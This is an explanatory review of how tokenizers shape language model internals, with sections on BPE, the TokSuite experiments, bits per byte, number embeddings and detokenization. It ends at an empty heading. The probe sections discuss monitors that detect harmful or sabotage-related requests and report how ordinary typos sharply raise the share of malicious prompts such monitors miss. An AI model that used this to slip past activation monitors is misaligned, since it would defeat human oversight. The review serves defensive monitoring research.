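# How tokenization shapes what language models learn, and whether safety probes survive a change of tokenizer

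## What are tokenizers, features and probes?

A language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text from the pieces before it. These pieces, called tokens, may be words, parts of words or single bytes. A tokenizer is the fixed procedure that cuts text into tokens from a set list, the vocabulary, before the network processes it. Developers usually choose a tokenizer before training, often without much thought, and keep it for the life of the model. For example, Meta reused the tokenizer of GPT-2, an older OpenAI model, for its OPT models (Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues, 2026, *TokSuite*).

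The network computes long lists of numbers at every token. Researchers study these numbers to find out what a model represents, and they train small classifiers, called probes, to detect signs of harm in them. Because the numbers are computed for each token, the choice of tokenizer could affect both kinds of work.

### Cutting text into tokens

Most current language models use byte-pair encoding (BPE), which began in 1994 as a data compression method. *Neural Machine Translation of Rare Words with Subword Units* (Sennrich, Haddow and Birch, 2015) adapted BPE to translation networks, which had vocabularies of 30,000 to 50,000 whole words and could not represent any others. The algorithm starts with single characters and counts every adjacent pair in a training corpus. It joins the most frequent pair into a new token, then recounts and repeats until the vocabulary reaches the size the developer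 wants.

Their toy corpus has four words: "low" five times, "lower" twice, "newest" six times and "widest" three times. A dot marks the end of each word. The pair "e s" occurs nine times, six in "newest" and three in "widest". Two other pairs tie with it, and the program picks the one that came first.

| Merge | Pair joined | Count | "lower" | "newest" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| start | | | l o w e r · | n e w e s t · |
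| 1 | e + s | 9 | l o w e r · | n e w es t · |
| 2 | es + t | 9 | l o w e r · | n e w est · |
| 3 | est + · | 9 | l o w e r · | n e w est· |
| 4 | l + o | 7 | lo w e r · | n e w est· |
| 5 | lo + w | 7 | low e r · | n e w est· |

Five merges shrink the corpus from 95 tokens to 54. To tokenize a new word, the tokenizer splits it into characters and applies the merges in the order it learned them. "Lowest", which is not in the corpus, becomes "low" and "est·". A linguist would split it in the same place, but the tokenizer's split comes from frequency alone, so a different corpus could produce a different one. A tokenizer that learned from web pages full of the typo "teh" may well have a token for "teh".

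Most BPE tokenizers today start from bytes instead of characters. Computers store text as bytes, each of which has 256 possible values, so a vocabulary that includes all 256 values can spell any string. An English letter takes one byte, and many other characters take two to four. Most tokenizers also don't merge across spaces, so "New York" is two tokens no matter how common it is.

BPE applies its merges in a fixed order, so it always splits a given text the same way, called the canonical tokenization. The same vocabulary can also spell the text with other splits. In *Broken Tokens?*, Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) give the example of "cat" with a space before it, which could be one token, or a space and "cat", or a space, "c" and "at". A string of *n* characters has up to 2^(*n*−1) splits. Ordinary training uses only the canonical tokenization.

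WordPiece and Unigram also produce subword vocabularies. WordPiece merges smaller pieces into larger ones, as BPE does, but picks the merge that most raises the likelihood of the training text. Unigram starts with a very large set of candidate pieces and discards those whose removal lowers the likelihood least.

A byte-level model dispenses with learned pieces and takes single bytes as its input. ByT5, a byte-level model from Google, has a vocabulary of 259 entries: the 256 byte values and three special symbols. (A BPE tokenizer that starts from bytes still produces subwords, so a model that uses one is not byte-level in this sense.)

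Models of DNA often use k-mers, strings of *k* consecutive letters, as tokens. DNA has four letters, so there are 4^*k* possible k-mers, or 64 for *k* = 3 and 4,096 for *k* = 6. The k-mers aren't learned from data, but the developer has to decide whether neighbouring tokens overlap. The sequence ACGTAC gives ACG, CGT, GTA and TAC with overlap, and only ACG and TAC without. Without overlap, adding one letter at the front changes every later token.

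A short string shows how the schemes differ. Altıntaş and colleagues ran "doctor", and the same word with a typo, through real tokenizers. The subword tokenizers attach the space, shown here as an underscore, to the token after it.

| Tokenizer | Vocabulary size | "doctor doctro" | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| ByT5 | 259 | d, o, c, t, o, r, _, d, o, c, t, r, o | 13 |
| GPT-4o | 200,000 | doctor, _doct, ro | 3 |
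| Llama-3.2 | 128,256 | doctor, _do, ct, ro | 4 |

Both subword tokenizers encode the correctly spelled word as one token. When two letters are swapped, each tokenizer splits the word into different fragments. On ordinary English, Altıntaş and colleagues count 1.24 tokens per word for GPT-4o's tokenizer and 4.40 for ByT5's. Other languages can require many more tokens per word. GPT-2's tokenizer, which was trained only on English, uses 1.30 tokens per English word and 4.91 per Farsi word.

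### From a token to an activation

The tokenizer gives the model a list of whole-number IDs, one per token. The model uses each ID to look up a row in a table, and that row, a vector of perhaps a few thousand learned numbers, is the token's embedding. The IDs don't encode spelling, so the embedding for "_doct" contains information about the letters d, o, c and t only if the model learned it during training.

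The vector then passes through the layers of the network, often several dozen of them. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) presents this as a running sum. Write *h*₀(*t*) for the embedding at position *t*. Each layer ℓ adds two vectors to what is already there:

*h*_ℓ(*t*) = *h*_{ℓ−1}(*t*) + attention_ℓ(*t*) + feedforward_ℓ(*t*)

The attention part brings in information from other positions, and the feed-forward part transforms the vector at position *t*. The resulting vector, *h*_ℓ(*t*), is called the activation at position *t* after layer ℓ. The model uses the last layer's activation to compute the probability that each vocabulary entry is the next token. The tokenizer therefore determines both what the model receives and what it predicts.

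In a model that writes from left to right, attention only reaches backwards, so an activation can carry information only about the text up to the end of its own token. In the example above, the Llama-3.2 tokenizer produces a token that ends after "doctor do", and so does ByT5's, as its ninth token. GPT-4o's tokenizer doesn't, because its second token runs on to the end of "doctor doct". All three produce a token that ends with the first "doctor" and another that ends with the string.

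A prompt of *T* tokens produces *T* activations at each layer, one per token, and probes read these activations. *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026) uses probes to find errors, and it gives them either the last token's activation or the average over all tokens. In both cases, the tokenizer determines how many activations there are and where in the text each token ends.

### Features, autoencoders and latents

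A feature is a property of the input that the model represents. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, give "is written in French" and "mentions a dog" as examples. In the usual simplified picture each feature *i* has its own direction *w*ᵢ in activation space, and an activation is a sum of these directions, each multiplied by the strength *f*ᵢ of its feature:

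*h* = *f*₁*w*₁ + *f*₂*w*₂ + … + *f*_d*w*_d

Models appear to represent more features than an activation has dimensions, so the features' directions cannot all be at right angles. If two directions of length one have a dot product of 0.3, and their features have strengths 2 and 1, then reading along the stronger feature's direction gives 2.3 instead of 2. Such errors stay small as long as only a few features are active at once. Some features don't fit this picture of single directions. Days of the week and months of the year, for example, seem to lie on circles in a plane.

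Nobody has a list of a model's features, so researchers estimate them, most often with a sparse autoencoder (SAE). An SAE is a second, much smaller network that learns to rewrite activations as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary:

*z* = σ(*Uh* + *a*),  *ĥ* = *Dz* + *c*

The function σ sets most entries of *z* to zero. The columns of *D* are the dictionary's directions, and *ĥ* is the reconstruction. Training adjusts *U*, *a*, *D* and *c* to make *ĥ* close to *h* while keeping the number of non-zero entries in *z* low. The dictionary is far wider than the activation; one for GPT-4 had 16 million entries. Shi and colleagues call the entries latents and keep the word "feature" for what the model represents, because the method has yet to establish whether a latent matches a feature. An SAE returns a reconstruction even when the true features don't have the form it assumes.

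### Linear probes

An SAE starts without labels. A probe starts from a property that someone has chosen, such as "this request is harmful", and a set of examples with the right answers attached. A linear probe computes a score from one activation:

score = *w* · *h* + *b*

Here *w* is a vector of weights with the same length as the activation, and *b* is a single number. The linear probes in *Telling FIBS* (2026), which detect sabotage, have this form, except that they divide *h* by a fixed constant to limit its size. Training changes only *w* and *b*, not the language model. It adjusts them to reduce the loss on each example, log(1 + *e*^(−*y* · score)), where *y* is +1 for a positive example and −1 for a negative one. For a positive example, a score of 3 gives a loss of about 0.05, and a score of −3 gives a loss of about 3.05.

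A successful probe shows that a model's activations contain the information in a form that a weighted sum can extract, but not that the model uses it. Shi and colleagues point out that a weighted sum can extract many properties of the input even from networks with random, untrained weights.

### How good is a probe?

The most common measure of a probe's performance is AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) defines it as the chance that a random positive case scores above a random negative one, with ties counting as half. A perfect probe scores 1 and random guessing scores 0.5.

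Besides ranking cases, a working monitor needs a threshold above which it raises an alarm, and whoever runs it can tolerate only so many false alarms. Recall at a fixed false-alarm rate measures how well the monitor does within that limit. It is the share of harmful cases that the monitor catches when its threshold is set to flag, say, 5% of harmless cases.

Suppose a probe scores 20 harmless requests and five harmful ones. One harmless request scores 0.82, another scores 0.60, and the other 18 score lower. With a threshold of 0.70, the probe gives one false alarm in 20, or 5%. The table shows two ways the probe's performance can get worse.

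| Situation | Scores of the harmful requests | AUROC | Caught at 0.70 | Most it can catch with one false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At first | 0.95, 0.92, 0.90, 0.85, 0.80 | 0.99 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Harmful scores slip | 0.93, 0.88, 0.68, 0.65, 0.62 | 0.97 | 2 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| A harmless score also rises, from 0.60 to 0.75 | 0.93, 0.88, 0.68, 0.65, 0.62 | 0.94 | 2 of 5 | 2 of 5 |

If only the harmful scores drop, the threshold is out of date, and lowering it to 0.61 catches all five harmful requests again without flagging any harmless ones. Once a harmless score has moved into the gap, no threshold separates the two groups. AUROC barely changes in either case because it averages over all 100 pairs of a harmful and a harmless request. A harmful request that scores below the top 5% of harmless ones still scores above the other 95%, but the monitor misses it.

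Real probes do the same. David, Fomin and LeVi (2026), in *Latent Undertow*, trained a linear probe to detect malicious prompts from the activation at the last token of the user's message, then added a few ordinary typing errors to each test message. AUROC went from 0.9980 to 0.9925. Recall at a 1% false-alarm rate went from 97.4% to 85.4%, so the share of malicious prompts that got through rose from 2.6% to 14.6%, more than five times as many. Resetting the threshold could not restore the original performance. (Typing errors change the letters as well as the tokens, so the drop cannot be put down to tokenization alone.)

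The gap can be wide even when the input is unaltered. One monitor that Gao tested, which combines activations with the visible text to recognise high-stakes requests, has an AUROC of 0.957 but catches only 64% of them at a threshold meant to give 5% false alarms.

Establishing a low false-alarm rate also takes many harmless cases. By Gao's formula, setting a threshold with a 5% false-alarm rate at 95% confidence takes at least 59 independent harmless cases, and a 1% rate takes at least 299. The rate also depends on whether a case is a single check or a whole task. If a monitor has ten independent chances to raise a false alarm during a task, a 5% rate per chance becomes 40% per task. A monitor that checks every token would have more chances under a tokenizer that splits text into more tokens, but neighbouring scores are surely correlated, so the rate per task would probably rise less steeply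 than if they were independent.

### What a change of tokenizer might do

The choice of tokenizer may change what a model learns. Altıntaş and colleagues use the word "dogs" as an example. If the vocabulary has "dog" and "s", the model can reuse what it has learned about "dog" but must combine it with the plural. If "dogs" is a single token, the model has to learn the animal and the plural together from occurrences of that token. The two models might still form the same features within a few layers, or the difference might persist through the last layer. Comparing two published models rarely settles this, because they also differ in training data, size and design. Altıntaş and colleagues therefore trained 14 models that share their architecture, data and starting weights and differ only in the tokenizer.

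Changes to the tokenizer or the split test a probe to different degrees. The mildest change is to give the same model the same text in a non-canonical split. The weights *w* still fit the activations, but the probe may be reading from a position where the model has put the word together differently. Giving a trained model a new tokenizer is a bigger change, because it replaces the embeddings that every later layer builds on. Moving the probe to another model family is harder still, because the activations may differ in length, and even if they don't, a direction need not mean the same thing in both models. Almost all experiments between families change the tokenizer, the training data and the architecture together, so any of these could explain a probe's failure. Success is more informative about the tokenizer, because the probe has worked despite all three changes.

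## What changes in a model when only its tokenizer is changed?

The cleanest way to find out what a tokenizer does to a model is to train the model several times, changing only the tokenizer. Two recent projects did this on a large scale. Both measured how well the models answer questions and predict text, and both found mostly small differences between tokenizers. Researchers know less about what changes inside the model. The best evidence concerns numbers, where the way a tokenizer splits digits can determine whether a probe can read a number's remainder after division from its embedding.

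### The TokSuite models

Altıntaş and colleagues trained 14 TokSuite models, all with the same design as Llama-3.2-1B, a small Meta model with about a billion parameters outside its embedding table. Each model uses a different existing tokenizer, with vocabularies ranging from 259 to about 256,000 entries. They trained each model on about 100 billion tokens, of which 40 billion were English and the rest were split equally among Chinese, Turkish, Italian and Farsi.

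The models have different vocabularies, so their embedding tables have different rows. To give the models the same starting weights for the tokens they share, the researchers pooled all 14 vocabularies, gave each entry a random starting vector, and copied the relevant vectors into each model. If two vocabularies both contain "dog", the two models start with the same vector for it. The tables still differ in size, so a model with a larger vocabulary has more parameters in total.

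To test the models, the researchers wrote easy multiple-choice questions ("The capital of France is") that most of the models answer correctly. Native speakers of the five languages then altered the questions in ways that real users might, with typing errors, missing accents, the wrong keyboard or decorative Unicode letters. This gave about 5,000 test items. The score is the relative drop in accuracy:

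drop = (accuracy on original questions − accuracy on altered questions) / accuracy on original questions

A model that falls from 80% to 60% has a drop of 0.25. The table shows eight of the 14 models.

| Tokenizer | Vocabulary size | Text seen in training | Accuracy on original questions | Average drop | Drop for English spelling and grammar errors | Drop for Unicode styling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
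| TokenMonster | 32,000 | 216 GB | 0.76 | 0.17 | 0.08 | 0.51 |
| ByT5 | 259 | 100 GB | 0.80 | 0.22 | 0.04 | 0.53 |
| Comma | 64,000 | 279 GB | 0.84 | 0.22 | 0.05 | 0.61 |
| XGLM | 256,008 | 477 GB | 0.86 | 0.22 | 0.10 | 0.11 |
| GPT-4o | 200,000 | 467 GB | 0.85 | 0.24 | 0.08 | 0.55 |
| Llama-3.2 | 128,256 | 452 GB | 0.87 | 0.26 | 0.11 | 0.59 |
| Gemma-2 | 256,128 | 471 GB | 0.86 | 0.26 | 0.14 | 0.57 |
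| Tekken | 130,000 | 437 GB | 0.85 | 0.27 | 0.18 | 0.54 |

Tokenizer design explains some of these results. XGLM's tokenizer first converts decorative letters to ordinary ones, so they barely affect the model's score. With a typical score for decorative letters, its average drop would be about 0.26 instead of 0.22. ByT5 does well on spelling errors because a wrong letter changes only a byte or two of its input, whereas a subword tokenizer may split the whole word differently. When a misplaced space turns the Turkish phrase "gün sayısı" (number of days) into "güns ayısı", Llama-3.2's tokenizer produces four tokens instead of two: "gü", "ns", "ay" and "ısı".

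TokenMonster's result is more surprising because its vocabulary is small and comes only from English text. Altıntaş and colleagues suspect that consistency is the reason. Many tokenizers have one token for "hello" and another for "hello" with a space in front, but TokenMonster treats them as the same, so the model more often gets the same input for the same word.

The researchers trained the Llama-3.2 version three times from different random initial weights, and the average drop was 0.24, 0.26 and 0.27. Nine of the 14 tokenizers fall within that range, so the differences between their averages could be noise. Individual categories can separate tokenizers more clearly. On English spelling and grammar errors, the three Llama-3.2 runs range from 0.09 to 0.12, while ByT5 scores 0.04 and Tekken 0.18.

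The relative drop also makes models with low initial accuracy look more robust than they are. Multiplying the averages in the table gives a rough accuracy on altered questions of 63% for TokenMonster and 64% for Llama-3.2. By this estimate, TokenMonster's model does about as well as Llama-3.2's on altered questions and worse on original ones. In a side experiment that suggests the same problem, Altıntaş and colleagues converted their Gemma-2 model's token probabilities into byte probabilities without retraining. The average drop shrank from 0.26 to 0.17, the same as TokenMonster's, but accuracy on the original questions fell from 0.86 to 0.65.

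### Equal tokens, unequal text

Every model trained on the same number of tokens, but the amount of text differed, as the third column of the table shows. A ByT5 token is one byte and a Gemma-2 token covers nearly five bytes on average, so the ByT5 model trained on 100 GB of text and the Gemma-2 model on 471 GB. This flaw is hard to avoid, because giving every model the same text would have meant different numbers of training steps, which the researchers thought worse.

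In another version of the experiment, models with four of the tokenizers (Llama-3.2, Gemma-2, Comma and Qwen-3) trained on identical text, which amounted to 170 billion tokens for Comma and 105 billion for Llama-3.2. Their average drops ranged from 0.23 to 0.25, compared with 0.22 to 0.26 in the main experiment. Comma had the lowest drop of the four in the main experiment, but Llama-3.2 had the lowest in this one. The amount of text therefore doesn't seem to matter much for robustness, and neither does the choice among these four tokenizers.

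This check left out ByT5 and TokenMonster, the two models trained on the least text. ByT5 would need about 450 billion training tokens to cover as much text as the Llama-3.2 model. Training on less text is unlikely to have made ByT5 more resistant to typos, but it may well explain its lower accuracy on the original questions.

Altıntaş and colleagues conclude that the tokenizer matters more for robustness than model size or training does, but their tests of commercial-scale models make this conclusion look too strong. Size made little difference among their own Llama-3.2 models, which had average drops of 0.26, 0.26 and 0.22 at 300 million, 1 billion and 7 billion parameters. But the published Qwen3-8B has an average drop of 0.11, while the TokSuite model with the same tokenizer has 0.26. The published model is larger and was trained for far longer on different data, and together these differences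 change the drop by more than switching from the worst tokenizer in TokSuite to the best.

TokSuite also can't show which part of a tokenizer causes a result, because real tokenizers differ in vocabulary size, algorithm, training text, and treatment of spaces and digits all at once. To separate these effects, researchers need purpose-built tokenizers and a way to compare the models that use them.

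### Bits per byte

The obvious way to compare two language models is by their loss, the average of −log₂ *p* over all tokens, where *p* is the probability that the model gave to the token that came next. This fails when the tokenizers differ. Suppose one tokenizer cuts a 100-byte sentence into 20 tokens and the model spends 5 bits on each. Another cuts it into 25 tokens, and its model spends 4 bits on each. The second model has the lower loss per token, but both need 100 bits for the sentence. Researchers therefore divide by the number of bytes, which doesn't depend on the tokenizer:

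bits per byte = (tokens / bytes) × (bits / token)

Both models in the example score 1.0, and lower is better. (Altıntaş and colleagues report that their models reached similar bits per byte, but they describe dividing the loss by log₂ of the vocabulary size, which is a different calculation.)

Bits per byte depends on the tokenizer even for models that have learned nothing, as Schaeffer and Koyejo (2026) show in *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them*, though many papers call it tokenizer-independent. An untrained model gives all *V* entries in its vocabulary roughly equal probability, so it needs log₂ *V* bits for every token. If the tokens are single bytes, that is 8 bits per byte. With a BPE vocabulary of 24,000, it is 14.6 bits per token, or 3.6 bits per byte if a token covers four bytes. Beyond a certain vocabulary size, new entries are so rare that they barely reduce the number of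 tokens in a text, while every token needs more bits. The vocabulary size that gives an untrained model the fewest bits per byte is about 24,000 for English web text, 504 for Hindi and 117,000 for Russian.

The untrained model has this head start because the BPE vocabulary itself came from data. Common strings are single tokens, so even random guessing over the vocabulary gives common text a higher probability than rare text. Schaeffer and Koyejo prove that no measure can do all of the following at once:

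- give the best expected score only to the true distribution of text;
- give the same score to any two models that assign every text the same probability;
- give all untrained models the same score.

Bits per byte is a good measure of which combination of tokenizer and model encodes a text in the fewest bits, but it is a poor predictor of how well the model does anything else. Across 85 tokenizers on the same 24-layer network, its correlation was −0.30 with scores on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, and 0.02 with scores on BLiMP, a grammar test.

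Multiple-choice questions show part of the reason. A model's loss on the right answer, measured in bits, has two parts. The first depends on how likely the model is to respond with any of the listed options, and the second on how likely it is to pick the right one among them. Accuracy depends only on the second part. In 49 published models, including the TokSuite ones, changing the tokenizer mostly affected the first part.

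### 54 tokenizers, 31 languages

In *Language-Specific Effects of Tokenizer Choice in Multilingual Language Models*, Meister, Altıntaş and Bosselut (2026) used bits per byte to compare 54 tokenizers. They built 52 of these themselves, with vocabularies of about 128,000 entries, so that they could change one design choice at a time. They trained 123 models, including repeats with new random seeds and smaller versions. The models in the main comparison have 1.27 billion parameters and were trained on 9.2 billion tokens. The test text was a set of sentences that people had translated into all 31 training languages.

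The language of the text accounts for 99.4% of the variation in bits per byte, as expected, since scripts differ in how many bytes they need per character. But within each of the 31 languages, bits per byte varied more between tokenizers than between repeated runs with the same tokenizer. The standard deviation across tokenizers was largest for Chinese, at 0.062 bits per byte. Scores on a grammar test also varied more between tokenizers than between repeated runs in 21 of 24 languages.

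No tokenizer was best in every language, and 16 of the 54 came first in at least one. Rankings agreed only moderately between pairs of languages, with an average Kendall correlation of 0.42 (1 means identical rankings and 0 means unrelated ones). The choice of tokenizer mattered most for languages with little training data. For the ten smallest languages, though, the rankings largely agreed, and the tokenizer with the best overall average never ranked lower than 11th.

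Leaving a language out of the tokenizer's training text raised bits per byte in all 31 languages. Meister and colleagues found that giving small languages a larger share of that text also made things worse. Tamil, which got the largest share under one scheme, had the largest increase of any language, 0.267 bits per byte. They suspect that the model had too little Tamil text to learn good embeddings for all the new Tamil tokens. That would fit their finding that the increase was only 0.14 when they trained on a larger corpus without repeating any documents.

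The amount of text is also a confound, because a model whose tokenizer produces fewer tokens sees more text within the same token budget. When the researchers retrained selected pairs of models on equal amounts of text, one of their 25 comparisons of design choices reversed. Models whose tokenizers compress text well also had lower bits per byte, but after the researchers adjusted for the amount of text each model had seen, this link was significant under only one of four adjustment methods. Some earlier papers may have credited compression for an effect of the extra text.

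### From behaviour to features

None of these results shows whether the models form different features. Two models could answer equally well with quite different activations, or form the same features and still respond differently to a typo. The TokSuite models are public, and their shared starting weights make them suitable for a direct comparison of activations, but no one appears to have published one. The limited evidence available comes from studies of particular features in smaller models.

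Numbers are a useful test case because tokenizers split them so differently. The Llama-3.2 and GPT-4o tokenizers split long numbers into groups of up to three digits, so "12345" becomes "123" and "45". The Qwen-3 and Gemma-2 tokenizers make every digit a separate token. A Llama model therefore has an embedding for 123, while a Qwen model has to build a representation of it from three tokens.

Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Convergent Evolution*, studied the embeddings of the numbers 0 to 999, each of which is one token for Llama-3. Take one dimension of the embedding and write down its value for 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 999. In many models the values go up and down in a regular rhythm. A Fourier transform measures how strong the rhythm is at each period *T*. Writing *e*(*n*) for the embedding of *n*, and *N* for the count of numbers:

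*F*(1/*T*) = (1/√*N*) Σₙ *e*(*n*) · exp(−2π*in*/*T*)

Every model that Fu and colleagues examined has spikes, or large values, at periods 2, 5 and 10. These include language models of several designs and word embeddings that predate large language models. The spikes do not necessarily mean that all of these models encode whether a number is even and what its last digit is.

### Why a spike isn't enough

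To test this, Fu and colleagues trained linear probes to read the remainder of *n* after division by *T* from *e*(*n*). They scored the probes with Cohen's κ, which corrects for guessing:

κ = (accuracy − 1/*T*) / (1 − 1/*T*)

A probe's κ is 0 if it does no better than guessing and 1 if it is perfect. Several networks of up to about 300 million parameters were trained on the same 10 billion tokens, with the Llama-3 tokenizer. In a transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, κ was 0.96 for remainders modulo 2 and 0.85 for remainders modulo 10. In an LSTM, an older design, κ was near zero, even though the LSTM's spike at period 10 was larger than the transformer's.

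Suppose we group numbers by their last digit and average the embeddings in each group. Fu and colleagues prove that the total Fourier power at period 10 and its harmonics equals *N* times the variance between these averages. If that power is zero, the averages are identical and a linear probe has no signal to use. Even when the power is high and the averages differ, the numbers within each group may be scattered so widely that the groups overlap.

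Their proof uses embeddings with a single dimension:

*e*(*n*) = *A* × (last digit of *n*) + *B* × (*n* without its last digit)

The table shows what happens with *A* = 5 and two choices of *B*.

| *n* | *e*(*n*) with *B* = 0.03 | *e*(*n*) with *B* = 50 |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 35.00 | 35 |
| 17 | 35.03 | 85 |
| 987 | 37.94 | 4,935 |
| 8 | 40.00 | 40 |
| 988 | 42.94 | 4,940 |

With the small *B*, numbers ending in 7 all lie between 35 and 38, and those ending in 8 start at 40, so a probe can separate them perfectly. With the large *B*, the numbers lie in their ordinary order, so their last digits cycle from 0 to 9. A linear probe can only cut the line into ten stretches, one for each digit, and almost every stretch of useful length contains all ten digits equally. Its accuracy therefore can't exceed 10.9%, compared with 10% for guessing. The group averages are still exactly as far apart as with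 the small *B*, so the power at period 10 is identical.

A spike can even appear without any learning. Fu and colleagues found the same periods in a count of how often each number occurs in the training text, presumably because people write round numbers more often. When they replaced every number in the text with a random one drawn at the same frequencies, the transformer's spikes stayed but the probes fell to chance. When they kept realistic sequences of numbers but moved them into unrelated text, the probes' κ modulo 10 fell from 0.85 to 0.29. How well probes can read remainders therefore depends on the context in which numbers appear, while the frequencies of the numbers are enough to produce the spikes.

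These experiments vary the network and the data but keep the tokenizer fixed. They matter for comparing tokenizers because similar-looking patterns in two models don't guarantee that the same linear probe, or any linear probe, will work on both.

### Addition with one token or several

In another set of experiments, Fu and colleagues did vary how numbers become tokens. They trained transformers from scratch on nothing but addition problems, again with up to three digits per token. Take 123,456 + 789,789 = 913,245. Each number is two tokens, and the model has to produce "913" and then "245". The last three digits of the operands add up to 1,245, which doesn't fit in one token, so the right token is 245 and 1 carries over. In general, each token of the answer is

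*cᵢ* = (*aᵢ* + *bᵢ* + carry) mod 1000

A model that learns this has to treat 1,245 and 245 as the same, as a clock treats 13 and 1. Because 10 divides 1,000, the last digit of the answer depends only on the last digits of the operands and the carry, so embeddings that group numbers by last digit are useful. These models use the same table to read tokens and to predict them, so training adjusts the embeddings directly.

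If every number and every sum is at most 999, each number is one token, no sum wraps around, and the data contains no evidence that 1,000 is special.

| Experiment | Tokens per number | Result of the probes modulo 2, 5 and 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers of 1 to 9 digits | 1 to 3 | Near-perfect with both training algorithms |
| Sums up to 999 | 1 | Near chance |
| Numbers of up to 6 digits, 3 digits per token | 1 or 2 | Successful |
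| Numbers of up to 6 digits, 6 digits per token | Mostly 1 | Unsuccessful |

The first two rows differ in more than tokenization. There are only about 500,000 problems with sums up to 999, so the models saw each one about a thousand times. In some runs they memorised the answers without learning to add. With the AdamW optimizer, the model learned to solve new problems with one random seed but not with another.

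The last two rows are the better test because the task is the same and only the tokenizer changes. But a tokenizer with six digits per token needs up to a million number tokens where the other needs a thousand, so each one appears far less often in training. That rarity could explain some of the failure.

Fu and colleagues repeated the six-digit task in other number bases and found that wrapping around isn't sufficient either. The probes could read remainders modulo 3, 5 and 15 in base 15 but stayed at chance in base 16, although sums carry in the same way in both. Fu and colleagues suggest this is because 10 and 15 are products of two numbers with no common factor (2 × 5 and 3 × 5), so a model can solve two smaller problems and combine the answers, whereas 16 can't be split this way. A tokenizer that cuts numbers into pieces makes remainders useful, but whether the model learns them also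 depends on the arithmetic.

The tokenizer may matter less for models that learn from ordinary text. Fu and colleagues probed eight published models with 124 million to 671 billion parameters. For numbers that are a single token, κ was at least 0.98 modulo 2, 5 and 10 in every model. They also tested seven of the models on numbers up to 999,999, which take two or three tokens. κ was still at least 0.97 when they read the activation at the last token in a middle layer. The last digit is readable in all of these models, although they differ in tokenizer, data and size together.

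### Spaces and hidden letters

A tokenizer can also give a model a task it would not otherwise have. *Embryology of a Language Model* (Wang, Baker and colleagues, 2025) found an example in a two-layer transformer with 3 million parameters. The model uses a version of GPT-2's tokenizer with only 5,000 entries, which often splits a row of spaces, as in indented code, into one token per space.

Wang and colleagues measured how each attention head affects the prediction of each token, without using activations. Heads are the units that make up the attention part of a layer, and each layer has eight. For every token in its context, they estimated how the loss on that token and the loss on text in general vary together when the weights of one head change slightly. This gives each token a profile of 16 numbers, one per head. They then drew a map that places tokens with similar profiles close together.

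Most tokens form one long body on the map. Spaces that follow other spaces stick out from it in what the researchers call a "spacing fin", and the further out a space lies, the more spaces come before it. Some at the edge follow hundreds of others. The fin formed gradually during training, and three more models trained with other random seeds developed a similar overall layout. Wang and colleagues infer that the model has learned to count spaces, probably with many heads at once, though they haven't worked out how.

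They never varied the tokenizer, and they warn that the fin is probably prominent because of the one they used. The tokenizers in TokSuite suggest how much could change. GPT-2's full tokenizer also makes each space a separate token. Llama-3.2's can put a run of spaces into a single token, so the token's ID already identifies the run's length. XGLM's replaces any run with a single space before the model receives it, so the model could not form a feature for the run's length.

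Subword tokens hide the individual letters that bytes would show. A byte-level model can in principle get the length of "doctor" by counting positions, but a subword model has to learn the length, just as it has to learn the spelling. To count the characters in a line of text, a subword model would have to add up the learned lengths of its tokens. A byte-level model reading English doesn't need this step.

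## How do models rebuild words from token fragments?

When a tokenizer splits a word into several tokens, it can obscure the word's meaning as well as its spelling. Llama-2's tokenizer splits "northeastern" into "n", "ort", "he" and "astern", none of which means north or east. Models usually handle such words well because their early layers combine the fragments into a representation of the whole word, a process researchers call detokenization. If detokenization worked perfectly, every split of a text would lead to the same activations after the first few layers. In practice, it fails badly for some words.

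### The whole word at the last fragment

The idea that models rebuild words from token fragments dates from 2022, when researchers noticed neurons in early layers that respond to words made of several tokens. *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models* (Kamoda, Heinzerling and colleagues, 2025) describes one that responded to "Libertarian", which the tokenizer had split into "Libert" and "arian". Each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so the last fragment is the first position where the model has access to the whole word.

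In *From Tokens to Words*, Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024) looked for a representation of the whole word at its last token in Llama-2-7B, a Meta model with 32 layers. They took 10,000 English words of two to four tokens and made nonwords by shuffling tokens between words, keeping endings such as "ing" at the end. A classifier that compares each activation with its four nearest neighbours distinguished words from nonwords with up to 89% accuracy at the last token, but only 61% at the second-to-last, so familiar sequences of fragments can't explain most of the result.

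They then split single-token words into fragments, such as "cats" into "ca" and "ts", and checked which entry in the embedding table best matched the activation at the last fragment. By layer 15, the best match was the original word more than 80% of the time. With typos instead of splits, the figure was about 40%.

Words without their own token have no embedding to compare with, so Kaplan and colleagues inserted the last token's activation into a new prompt for repeating a word. With activations from layers 5 to 7, the model wrote out the full word 64% of the time, although it had never received such a vector as input. This suggests a way to add words to a model's vocabulary. But the model failed to reproduce 22.6% of the words with activations from any layer.

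The network's attention and feed-forward parts seem to contribute at different depths. In the first two or three layers, the last fragment attends strongly to the one before it, then that attention falls by up to 90%. A few layers later, the feed-forward part adds vectors that resemble the whole word's embedding. When Kaplan and colleagues removed those vectors, the share of words they could recover fell from 85% to 18%. That test is partly circular, because they chose the vectors for resembling the word and then measured the resemblance. A test on capital cities avoids this problem. The model named the right capital 88% of the time when the country's name was split in two. Removing the vectors that matched the country cut this to 41%, while removing the same number of randomly chosen vectors cut it to 74%.

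In *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs*, Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues (2024) found that the last fragment of a word also loses information about which tokens make up the word. They trained linear probes on Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B to identify the token at each position and the tokens just before it. At most positions, the probes get worse gradually from layer to layer. At the last token of a multi-token word or name, they get much worse within the first few layers. At the last token of "Star Wars", for example, they often can't identify "Star" or even "Wars". Accuracy doesn't drop this way at the first and middle tokens of names.

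Feucht and colleagues call this erasure and suggest that the model overwrites the fragments with the word. But the information may still be there in a form that a linear probe can't extract. The drop also doesn't reliably identify individual words. When the researchers used it to pick out the units that Llama-2-7B treats as words in Wikipedia articles, 44.9% of the sequences they found were multi-token words or names, compared with only 5% for Llama-3-8B.

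### Canonicity

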